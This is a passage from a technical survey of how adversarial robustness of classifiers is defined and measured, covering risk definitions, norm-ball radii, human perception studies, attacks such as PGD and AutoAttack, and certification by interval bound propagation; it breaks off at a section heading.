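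The size of this effect seems to depend on the learner. The same experiments also tested the swapping algorithm, which searches among short rules, here with at most eight variables, by adding, removing or exchanging variables. For targets with 20 or more variables, its three robustness values were almost equal. An eight-variable rule outputs 1 more often than such a target does. Flipping the zeros among the rule's variables, about four on average, changes the prediction to 1, which is usually wrong. The definitions disagreed most where the learned rule was much closer to constant than the true one.

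### The case for error-region risk, and its cost

Diochnos and colleagues recommend error-region risk as the default because it guarantees that the altered input is misclassified. It also assigns zero risk to the perfect classifier. Gourdeau's thesis adds that when α is large enough for the ball to contain every input, a constant classifier has the lowest corrupted-instance risk, whereas the true rule still has the lowest error-region risk.

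The usual reason for leaving out the true label of a perturbed point is practical. Wang, Webb and Rainforth write that error-region risk is typically not measurable, because perturbed points usually have no labels. Liu calls it inconvenient, since the true class is rarely known outside the training set, and works with the other two risks. Corrupted-instance risk requires only one label per test input.

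A further difficulty is that the data distribution may not supply a true label for an altered photograph. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that an image with noise added lies outside the set of regular images that the distribution covers. To label it, one has to assume a true rule that extends beyond the data. The textbook also allows for a class of "nonrelevant" inputs. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) handles the same difficulty by counting a perturbation as adversarial only if the input stays in the domain where the classifier has to give labels.

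Gourdeau and colleagues show that missing labels can prevent learning as well as measurement. Diochnos and colleagues advise choosing the right quantity first and approximating it afterwards, but because of this result, their advice helps less than it seems.

A simple example has two candidate rules, one that copies the first bit of the input and one that copies the second. The two bits are equal in all the data, so neither rule makes any errors on it and ordinary learning is trivial. For the same reason, no number of training examples can show which rule is true. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules give different answers, so any classifier is wrong under one of them. If a coin toss decides which rule is true, every learning algorithm has an expected error-region risk of at least 1/2 when the attacker can flip one bit.

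They generalize this to a theorem about sets of candidate rules on strings of bits. Unless the set is trivial, no algorithm can keep error-region risk low under every distribution using a polynomial number of examples, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. A set is trivial if it has only one rule, or two rules that disagree on every input. By contrast, Gourdeau's thesis cites earlier work that gives guarantees under every distribution for corrupted-instance risk. These guarantees are possible because the learner may copy the label of x to every point in the ball around x, which could introduce mistakes under error-region risk.

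Restricting the distribution helps only partly. When all strings of n bits are equally likely, Gourdeau and colleagues show that monotone conjunctions are learnable from a reasonable number of random examples if the number of bits the attacker can flip is proportional to log n, but not if it grows faster than log n. The thesis gives a more precise bound, showing that the number of examples must grow almost as fast as 2^(2α) when the attacker can flip α bits. The proof uses targets with 2α variables, which random examples almost never satisfy. The same problem affected FIND-S on 20-variable targets.

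A learner that may ask for the true label of any string it chooses does much better. It starts with the string of all ones, which every monotone conjunction labels 1. It then sets one bit at a time to 0 and asks for the label. If the label becomes 0, the true rule includes that bit. For 100-bit strings, 100 questions identify the true rule exactly, while 7,232 random examples usually left FIND-S with the wrong rule.

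Error-region risk is the better definition when someone can compute or look up c, as in a simulation or a task with a formal specification. For photographs, looking up c means asking a person to label each altered image. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer error-region risk, but they also suggest that requiring correct answers throughout a ball may be too strict.

### Counting only errors that leave the truth unchanged

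Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, take a different approach, with a stricter condition for an adversarial example. The classifier must be right about x, the true label must be the same at x and x′, and the classifier must be wrong about x′:

h(x) = c(x) = c(x′) ≠ h(x′).

They were responding to results implying that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. This seemed odd to them because people classify images accurately and aren't easily fooled by small changes. They trace the apparent conflict to an inexact definition of adversarial perturbations. Under the stricter definition, the true rule makes no errors and has no adversarial examples, so accuracy and robustness favour the same classifier.

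Suggala and colleagues also show that the older corrupted-instance definition leads to the same result if the true classes have a sufficient margin, meaning that inputs lie far enough from the true boundary that no ball around them crosses it. They show why this condition is necessary. The ten-bit rule lacks such a margin, and there the constant classifier has a lower corrupted-instance risk than the true rule.

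Other authors impose similar restrictions. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* uses the same three requirements and excludes the "nonrelevant" class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* also excludes perturbations that change the true label, but it counts a perturbation of size zero as adversarial if the classifier is already wrong about x.

Under the stricter definition, (α, γ)-robustness has a meaning that doesn't depend on accuracy or truth proximity. Whenever x′ meets the three requirements, h(x) equals the true label and h(x′) does not, so the two predictions differ. Every input with such an x′ therefore counts towards prediction-change risk. If a classifier is (α, γ)-robust, at most a share γ of inputs have an adversarial example in the strict sense, whatever the true rule is. This bound can be far too high, as it is for a perfect classifier on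 parity.

However, the strict definition also does not capture the weakness of the rule that FIND-S learns. That rule outputs 1 only when all 100 bits are 1, and the target also outputs 1 on that string. An attacker therefore can't turn a correct 0 into an incorrect 1, and the only input with a strict adversarial example is the string of all ones. The failures that affect 59% of strings at ten flips occur when the true label changes from 0 to 1 and the prediction stays at 0. Of the risks considered here, only error-region risk counts them. Such failures matter in fraud detection, for example, where someone may alter an ordinary transaction until it is fraudulent while the classifier still labels it ordinary.

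## Which changes count as small

The ball B(x, α) stands in for the changes that a person would not notice. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) remark that imperceptible change is a natural idea but very hard to formalize. Researchers therefore use a condition they can compute, that the change has length at most α. Pinot and colleagues regard this as sufficient for images because, for each way of measuring length, there is a threshold below which every change goes unnoticed. Some longer changes also go unnoticed, and even a visible change, such as brightening a photograph of a dog, can leave the true label the same.

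Four measures of length are common. If the change adds δ₁ to the first number of the input, δ₂ to the second and so on, they are:

| Name | Length of the change | What a small α allows |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest \|δᵢ\| | a slight change to every number |
| ℓ2 | the square root of the sum of δᵢ² | slight changes to many numbers or a larger one to a few |
| ℓ1 | the sum of all \|δᵢ\| | a fixed total, which may all go to one number |
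| ℓ0 | how many δᵢ are not zero | changes of any size to a few numbers |

Work on images mostly uses ℓ∞ or ℓ2. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes ℓ∞ with α = 8/255 as the most common setting for CIFAR-10 images. This setting lets each of an image's 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels with three values each) change by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

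### One classifier, several values of γ

A value of γ is meaningful only for a specified metric. Suppose an input consists of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, and h outputs 1 if their sum S is above 0 and 0 otherwise. An attacker has to push S across the decision boundary, the hyperplane S = 0, so the smallest γ depends on how far a change of length α in the chosen metric can move S.

Under ℓ∞, the attacker can shift all 3,072 numbers by α in the same direction. With α = 8/255, this moves the sum by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.4. The sum itself has mean 0 and standard deviation √3,072, or about 55.4. Therefore

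smallest γ under ℓ∞ = Pr( |S| ≤ 96.4 ) = 2Φ(1.74) − 1 ≈ 92%.

Under ℓ2, the best use of the same α is again to shift all the numbers equally, but each can now move by only α/√3,072. The sum moves by √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which gives

smallest γ under ℓ2 = Pr( |S| ≤ 1.74 ) = 2Φ(0.031) − 1 ≈ 2.5%.

Both results follow from a general formula for the distance to a hyperplane, which *From Approximation to Emergence* states. If a classifier multiplies the inputs by weights w, adds a constant b and checks the sign of the result, its pointwise robustness under ℓp is

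ρ(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The denominator is the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞, the square root of the sum of the squared weights for ℓ2, and the largest absolute weight for ℓ1. All the weights in the example are 1, so the three denominators are 3,072, 55.4 and 1.

The metric can even reverse a ranking, as a second classifier shows. This classifier outputs 1 if the first number is above 0, regardless of the others. It has one weight of 1 and 3,071 weights of 0, so its denominator is always 1.

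| Metric, with α = 8/255 | Smallest γ, sign of the sum | Smallest γ, sign of the first number |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 92% | 2.5% |
| ℓ2 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| ℓ1 | 0.045% | 2.5% |

The first-number classifier is much more robust under ℓ∞ and much less robust under ℓ1. Under ℓ0 with α = 1, both classifiers have a γ of 100%, because an attacker may change one number by any amount.

Part of the gap between 92% and 2.5% comes from using the same α on two different scales. Moving every number by 8/255 changes the input by an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, and at that ℓ2 radius the sum classifier has a γ of 92%, the same as under ℓ∞. But the first-number classifier also has a γ of 92% at that radius, compared with 2.5% under ℓ∞. No single conversion of the radius gives both classifiers the same γ under ℓ2 as under ℓ∞.

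### What people notice

Experiments with people give a rough idea of which radii are imperceptible. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers compared original and altered face photographs and did no better than chance at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Redgrave and Czajka found in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) that people almost always missed the smallest changes tested but sometimes noticed larger ones. According to *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), close inspection reveals the change in a minority of images at 8/255.

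How small a change looks depends on the attack as well as the radius. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks at the same radius of 16/255. Ten participants each saw ten images from every attack and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Since everyone had to choose half of the images, these figures rank the attacks but don't show how many changes were visible. A separate test mixed altered images from one of the two subtlest attacks with untouched ones. Participants flagged 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

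One remedy is to measure distance in a way that resembles human vision. LPIPS, a popular attempt, uses a neural network to compare two images, with lower values meaning they are more alike. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacks at 8/255 had an average LPIPS of 0.067. Resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has averages of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255.

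A low LPIPS does not prove that people cannot see a change, as both *RAID* and *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) warn. The best evidence for this comes from *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), which studied six "unrestricted" attacks that recolour an image or partly regenerate it without limiting pixel changes. In the study, 346 people rated real and altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Average ratings ranged from 0.59 to 1.03 for the real images and from −1.69 to −0.52 for the altered ones. No attack came close to the 0.2 difference in ratings that the study would have accepted as equivalent, although earlier papers had called such attacks imperceptible.

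Fazlija and colleagues then compared the ratings with 15 automatic measures of image similarity. Even the best measure rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings, and its correlation was close to zero for three of the attacks. The recolouring attack that people found easiest to spot ranked first on a combined score from eight automatic measures. All six attacks make fairly large changes, so the automatic measures may match human ratings better on changes of a few steps per pixel.

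*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* notes that learned metrics are neural networks and are themselves open to adversarial attack. A ball under such a metric could therefore contain images that look quite different to a person.

### A ball that contains other classes

If the ball is too large, truth proximity fails, because the ball contains points whose true label differs from that of x.

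This seems to happen even at the usual radius for CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that stayed correct on 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under attacks with α = 8/255. Three members of the team then labelled the altered versions of the other 2,629 images before labelling the originals. They were right about 64% of the time on average on the altered versions. Assuming people would label the remaining 7,371 altered images correctly, the team put human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%. They conclude that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label.

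That figure probably overestimates the attack's effect on these images, because the raters also made mistakes on the originals, which are small and sometimes unclear. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the altered versions, a difference equal to roughly 6% of the whole test set. The raters saw the originals second, so having already seen the altered versions may have helped them somewhat.

Bartoldson and colleagues also counted invalid images one by one, with the language model GPT-4 as a fourth rater. They accepted an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. Some showed nothing recognizable. In 39% of the invalid images, most human raters gave the same wrong label as the network.

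The roughly 280 images in this last group set a lower bound on γ. Each has a point in its ball that most of the raters assigned to another class. A classifier that agreed with those raters on every image would have to change its prediction within each of these balls, so its smallest γ on the test set would be at least 2.8%. The true lower bound may be much higher, because the attack searched for points that fool the network and would find points that fool people only by accident.

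The result also limits what we can infer from the gaps between classes. Yang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.212 for CIFAR-10, almost seven times 8/255. But this is a distance between images in the dataset, and an altered image that people assign to another class need not be in it.

The same paper offers separate evidence for a limit near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

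loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are constants. (Their full version also includes the quality of the data.) The first two terms shrink towards 0 as N and D grow, but E remains. When converted to accuracy, the fitted limit was about 90%, close to the human figure. This agreement fits the idea that invalid images cause the limit, but it is indirect evidence. The networks may fail on different images from people, and a limit of 90% is a long extrapolation from a best result of 73.71%.

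### Predictions that should have changed

On an invalid image, a classifier that keeps its prediction counts as robust although it may be wrong. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied this problem. In their terms, an invariance-based adversarial example is an altered input with

h(x′) = h(x) but c(x′) ≠ c(x),

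where c is the true label.

One example uses points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The classifier should identify which sphere a point lies on, but it computes the point's length from only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It is almost always right on random points. However, an attacker can take a point from the inner sphere and increase the ten ignored coordinates until the point lies on the outer sphere, which changes the true label but not the prediction. For a point on the outer sphere, the attacker can shift length from the other coordinates into the ignored ones, which changes the prediction while the point stays on the outer sphere. Prediction-change risk counts only the second failure.

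In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for such examples among MNIST's handwritten digits. Their program searched the training images of other digits for the one closest to a given test image after a small rotation or shift. It then altered the test image to resemble that digit as closely as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people labelled the results, and an example counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

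| Metric and radius | Made by | Images that became a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | program | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | program | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

Here too, the distance between classes in the dataset makes a radius seem safer than it is. MNIST images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them do not overlap, yet about a quarter of these balls contained an image that people read as another digit.

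Next, Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified network, whose developers had proved that it kept the correct label throughout the ball of radius 0.4 for at least 87% of test images. On the 100 images altered by program at that radius, the network still gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the prediction stays the same even when the alteration changes the correct label.

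Networks trained to resist ordinary attacks did worse than an undefended one. On the program's successful examples at radius 0.3, the undefended network's labels matched people's 33% of the time, while the labels from a network adversarially trained at the same radius never did. There were few successful examples, but the pattern held for both metrics, and agreement fell further as the training radius grew.

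Tramèr and colleagues use a model to explain why such training doesn't ruin ordinary accuracy. In the model, one feature, equal to −1/2 or +1/2, determines the true label. A second feature, equal to −1 or +1, is nearly irrelevant to the label in general, but in the cleaned-up dataset it almost always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on the dataset and stable under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.99. But a change of slightly more than 1/2 in the first feature is enough to reverse the true label without affecting the prediction. They suggest that the number of bright pixels in MNIST may be like the second feature, since it helps to identify an 8 in the dataset but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

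As a possible remedy, they rotated and shifted the training images before adding the adversarial changes. This improved agreement with people, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method yet improved resistance to invariance-based examples while preserving resistance to ordinary ones. The deceptive CIFAR-10 images from 2024 suggest that the problem is not limited to digits, although in that case the network made the same mistake as the people.

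### Harmless changes outside the ball

A ball can also leave out changes that matter. Shifting a white digit on a black background by one pixel changes some pixels at its edges from nearly 0 to nearly 1. This puts the ℓ∞ distance close to its maximum, although nobody would read the digit differently. Rotations have the same effect. The two-pixel crop mentioned earlier has about the same LPIPS as an attack at 8/255, but on any photograph with sharp edges it lies far outside the ℓ∞ ball.

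A ball large enough to include these changes would also include changes that alter the true label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* illustrates this with a photograph of rose hips. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours each changed the photograph by an ℓ∞ distance of 240/255 and left the fruit recognizable, while another change of the same size turned the fruit into a different object.

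An adversarial patch changes only one small region of an image, but it can change the pixels there by a large amount. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels alters 25 pixels, so it lies within an ℓ0 ball of radius 25. That ball also includes every other way of altering 25 or fewer pixels, and Tramèr and colleagues turned an image of a 3 into an image of a 5 by altering only 20. How visible a patch is also depends on how the attacker makes it. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean images with patched ones. They detected patches from one method 94.5% of the time and patches from another 4.2%.

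The recolouring attack in the study by Fazlija and colleagues shows that robustness inside a ball gives little protection against changes outside it. The attack succeeded on 92.2% of the images against a network that had been among the most robust of its type under ℓ∞ at 4/255. People easily noticed the new colours, which matters if the attacker has to stay hidden, but much less if a program processes the images and nobody looks at them.

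For text, it is unclear what the ball should be. Language software assigns arbitrary numbers to words or parts of words, so a small numerical difference does not indicate similarity. Counting altered words gives a proper metric, but it tracks meaning poorly. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its verdict, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the verdict. A list of permitted alternatives, such as versions with synonyms, can replace the ball, but even this requires an original sentence. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot can write any prompt, with no original x to stay close to.

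### A different radius for each input

Even with a suitable metric, a single α rarely suits every input. Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. A single α rules out changes to the true label only if it is below ε*(x) for every x. The input closest to another class therefore limits α for all the others, and inputs far from any other class are tested only on changes much smaller than their labels allow. In the example with a true threshold at 0 on the number line, ε*(x) is |x|, so a radius of 0.5 is too large for an input of 0.1 and much smaller than necessary for an input of 3.

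Replacing α with a function α(x) lets the radius vary between images. Since ε*(x) is unknown for photographs, a practical choice for a training image is half its distance to the nearest training image of another class. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image then keeps its prediction everywhere inside the ball of radius α(x) around each training image x. If the nearest training image of another class is at distance s from x, any point x′ less than s/2 from x is more than s/2 from every training image of another class, so its nearest training image has the same label as x.

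A classifier can therefore always be stable in these balls on the training images, but that stability may still be a mistake, because the nearest image of another class can be much farther away than the nearest point where the true label changes. For CIFAR-10, the smallest such radius would be 0.106, more than three times 8/255, and people see the wrong object in some images at 8/255. Choosing a variable radius also requires labels, so the definition loses one of its practical advantages.

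Tramèr and colleagues point out that no radius works for an input x if some harmless change is larger than ε*(x), the distance to the nearest change of true label. A classifier that is robust only within a smaller radius can still fail on the harmless change, while one that is robust within a larger radius must make an error on the harmful one. They also prove that a metric without this problem would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Under such a metric, every input would be closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class, so one could classify every input correctly by choosing the nearest of a set of labelled examples, one from each class.

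*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* therefore lets the permitted changes depend on direction as well as on the input. It calls a direction unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. The "threat" of a change δ compares its extent in each unsafe direction u with the distance g(x, u) at which the label first changes in that direction:

threat of δ at x = the largest value of (δ·u) / g(x, u) over all unsafe u,

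with negative values counted as 0. If δ turns x into an input of another class, it points in an unsafe direction and is at least as long as the distance to the label change, so its threat is at least 1. A perfect classifier thus never changes its prediction under changes with a threat below 1, whereas under a fixed ball it can have a large γ.

Computing the exact threat requires knowing the true label of every possible input. The practical version uses the directions from x to 50 representative training images of each other class, and half the distance to each image. The paper tested it on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, using 150 combinations of corruption type and severity. Any ℓ∞ radius small enough to exclude typical changes of class also excluded several harmless corruptions. The practical version separated class changes from harmless corruptions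 much better, about as well as DreamSim, a learned metric trained on human judgements of similarity.

The approximation uses 999 × 50 = 49,950 directions, but a typical ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers. So there are at least 100,000 independent directions in which a change of any size has a threat of 0, even though the exact measure might assign it a high threat. Redgrave and Czajka use a simpler restriction when they train networks. They forbid any change to the pixels that a person or another network marks as important, and keep an ordinary ℓ∞ limit for the rest.

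### The case for a fixed ball

A fixed ball remains the usual choice, partly because it is convenient. Defining it requires no knowledge of the task, and an attack can easily check whether a point lies inside it and move the point back if not. *From Approximation to Emergence* concedes that neither ℓ∞ nor ℓ2 models perception perfectly but defends both as explicit. Two laboratories that use the same metric and α test the same property, which would be hard to guarantee if each relied on its own panel of human judges.

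A fixed ball is useful because it gives a necessary test of correctness. If α is small enough for truth proximity to hold, the true label is the same throughout the ball, so a classifier whose prediction changes between two points in it must be wrong at one or both. Passing the test doesn't show that the classifier handles crops, patches or new colours correctly, but this argument doesn't depend on that.

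This argument depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, a perfect classifier would fail the test for most images, so a low γ is not desirable there. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the argument holds for most images. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues failed on 2,629 images, of which 1,902 were still valid. The invalid ones will matter more as networks improve, and Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing them from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Redgrave and Czajka instead test at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and give more weight to the smaller radii, where people seldom notice any change.

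Tramèr and colleagues argue that choosing a small radius is not enough. On MNIST, even networks trained at ℓ∞ radii below 0.1 were worse than an undefended network at recognizing that a digit had changed. This is a strong objection to making stability in a small ball the only goal of training, because the stability can extend beyond the ball to points where the prediction should change. The test itself remains valid, since a changed prediction inside the small ball is still an error. Jacobsen and colleagues likewise call norm-bounded robustness a useful benchmark task, and ask for separate, precise definitions of the failures it does not cover.

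## Searching the ball for a changed prediction

The definition uses the words "there exists", so an image counts towards γ if the classifier gives a different label to even one point in its ball. At α = 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 possible values, so the ball can contain 17^3,072 images, or roughly 10^3,780. An image whose prediction changes at only one of these points counts as much as an image whose prediction changes in half of its ball.

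A changed prediction also counts if nobody could find it. Suppose a programmer adds a secret rule to an image classifier. The rule checks which of 128 chosen colour values are odd, and changes the label if the pattern matches a key. Anyone who knows the key can make any image match by changing some of the 128 values by one step each, so every ball of radius 1/255 contains a changed prediction and the smallest γ is 100%. Without the key, a random guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of matching, about 1 in 3 × 10^38. If the program stores the key only in scrambled form, even reading the code would hardly help. A tester who misses these points could report almost the same γ as for the original classifier.

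### Why an exact check is hard

Showing that an input fails takes only one point in the ball and two runs of the classifier, but showing that it is safe requires ruling out every point in the ball. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed the verifier Reluplex, proved that this kind of question is NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units. A method that answered it quickly for every network could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody has found such a method.

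A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and m conditions, each requiring at least one of three things, such as "A or B or not C". Give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means yes, 0 means no and 1 − xᵢ stands for "not". Write ReLU(z) for the larger of z and 0. The network adds up two kinds of terms:

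- For each condition, 1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of its three parts). This reaches its maximum of 1 when the sum is at least 1.
- For each variable, ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2xᵢ). This reaches its maximum of 1 only when xᵢ is 0 or 1.

The total can reach n + m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. Let h output 1 when the total reaches n + m, and 0 otherwise. If every xᵢ is 1/2, the terms for the variables are all 0, so h outputs 0. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around this point includes every input with values from 0 to 1, so it contains a changed prediction exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast exact check of one ball would therefore quickly determine whether a given puzzle has a solution, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

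This result concerns the worst case, and many balls are much easier to check. For the rest, researchers settle for bounds. They run an attack on each test input to look for a changed prediction, or a verifier to prove that there is none. On the test set,

share with a change found ≤ smallest γ ≤ 1 − share with a certificate.

The inputs for which neither method succeeds remain undecided. Mu and Lim note that the gap between the two bounds is often substantial, and that few models do well on both.

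### Lower bounds from attacks

The standard attack is projected gradient descent. It uses a loss that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of this loss shows, for each colour value, whether raising it would raise the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues and Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, describe essentially the same procedure:

1. Start from a random point in the ball.
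2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step s in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that has left the ball back to its edge, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the correction in step 4,

next x′ = Π( x′ + s · sign(gradient of the loss at x′) ).

For example, a colour value might be 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with α = 8 and s = 2. If the random start puts it at 103 and every gradient step increases it, the value moves to 105, 107 and 109, and the correction then returns it to 108.

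Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 to make training examples. Durgule used 20 steps, each a quarter of the radius, to test small networks on pictures of clothing. He ran the attack from three random starts and counted an image as robust only if all three runs failed.

For a linear classifier with two labels, this search is exact if it runs for enough steps. The signs of the gradient are the same everywhere, so each input value moves to the end of its range that helps the attacker most. In a deep network, the signs vary across the ball, and the search can stall even when the ball contains an input with a changed prediction.

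A high loss also does not guarantee a changed prediction. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two altered versions of the same image, both made with a limit of 8/255:

| | Probability of the correct label | Highest probability of another label | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | unchanged |
| Second version | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | changed |

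Projected gradient descent maximizes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, so it favors the first version. But that version doesn't change the prediction, because the remaining probability is spread over nine other labels and none of them overtakes the correct one. Liu and colleagues propose an attack that also raises the probability of the strongest wrong label.

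The choice of loss can greatly affect an attack's success. In the PRBench experiments of Zhang and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 network stayed correct on 33.45% of images under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, but on none under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares the labels' scores directly. The first attack alone would have made the network look moderately robust.

AutoAttack, the usual test on benchmarks, reduces this problem by combining four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

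- Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, with the loss described above.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss that compares scores.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary, also aimed at particular labels, which looks for a nearby point across the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

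An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The combination therefore finds at least as many non-robust images as any single attack, and its fixed settings make scores easier to compare.

An attack designed for a particular network can still find changed predictions that AutoAttack misses. On the leaderboard RobustBench, a network with an added layer called MeanSparse had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals, which also makes gradients less informative. When testers used a smooth substitute for the layer in their gradient calculations, accuracy fell to 73.10% and the network lost first place. Another entry's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added attacks developed on the network it was built from.

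RobustBench excludes networks that use randomness or run an optimization procedure to classify each input, partly because these features often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. It also invites outside researchers to submit stronger attacks.

### Upper bounds from certificates

A failed attack does not rule out a changed prediction at the points it did not try. A certificate has to cover every point in the ball, and interval bound propagation is a simple way to do this. It works through the network layer by layer, computing for each unit a range that is certain to contain every value the unit can take on inputs in the ball.

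Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = a − b.

The classifier outputs 1 if the score is above 0, and 0 otherwise. At x = (1, 0.5), a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, so the score is 1 and the label is 1. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The inputs range from 0.8 to 1.2 for x₁ and from 0.3 to 0.7 for x₂.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ ranges from 1.1 to 1.9. The difference x₁ − x₂ is lowest when x₁ is lowest and x₂ is highest, so it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.
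3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. The lowest possible score is the lowest a minus the highest b, or 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. The highest is 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8.

The score stays above 0, which proves that the prediction never changes within this ball.

At radius 0.3, a ranges from 0.9 to 2.1. The difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so after ReLU, b ranges from 0 to 1.1. The computed range of the score is now −0.2 to 2.1, so the method gives no certificate, even though the prediction still never changes. The lower bound of −0.2 combines a = 0.9, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with b = 1.1, which requires x₁ = 1.3. No single input has both values, but interval bound propagation computes the range of the score as if a and b could vary independently.

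Splitting the ball into two cases solves the problem:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, then b = x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.4.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, then b = 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9.

Both are positive, which certifies the ball of radius 0.3. The nearest changed prediction is at distance 0.5, where x₂ reaches 0, but interval bound propagation without splitting certifies only radii below 0.25.

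Each unit whose input can be either positive or negative may double the number of cases, so a network with k such units can require up to 2^k cases. Modern verifiers avoid most of this work by discarding a case as soon as simple bounds settle it. α,β-CROWN, the verifier used in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), combines case splitting with linear bounds, which account for how units depend on shared inputs.

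Networks trained in the ordinary way usually give loose interval bounds. In the example, the bound on the change in either direction grows from α for each input to 2α for each hidden unit and 4α for the score, but the score can actually fall by at most 2α over these radii. In a deep network, such overestimates build up from layer to layer. Developers therefore train networks specifically to keep the ranges narrow, which usually lowers accuracy considerably.

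With more than two labels, the verifier has to prove that one label's score stays higher than every other label's. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) applies this test to the true label at 14 radii from 0 to 16/255 and records the largest radius at which each image passes. The same procedure with the predicted label would give an upper bound on γ at each of those radii.

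Another approach uses Lipschitz networks, which are built to limit how much their scores can change when the input changes. Suppose that no score can change by more than the largest change in any one input value. Within a ball of radius α, the leading score can then fall by at most α and any other can rise by at most α, so a lead of more than 2α certifies that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball. For α = 8/255, the lead must be more than about 0.063, and checking it takes one run of the network.

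### What benchmark scores imply about γ

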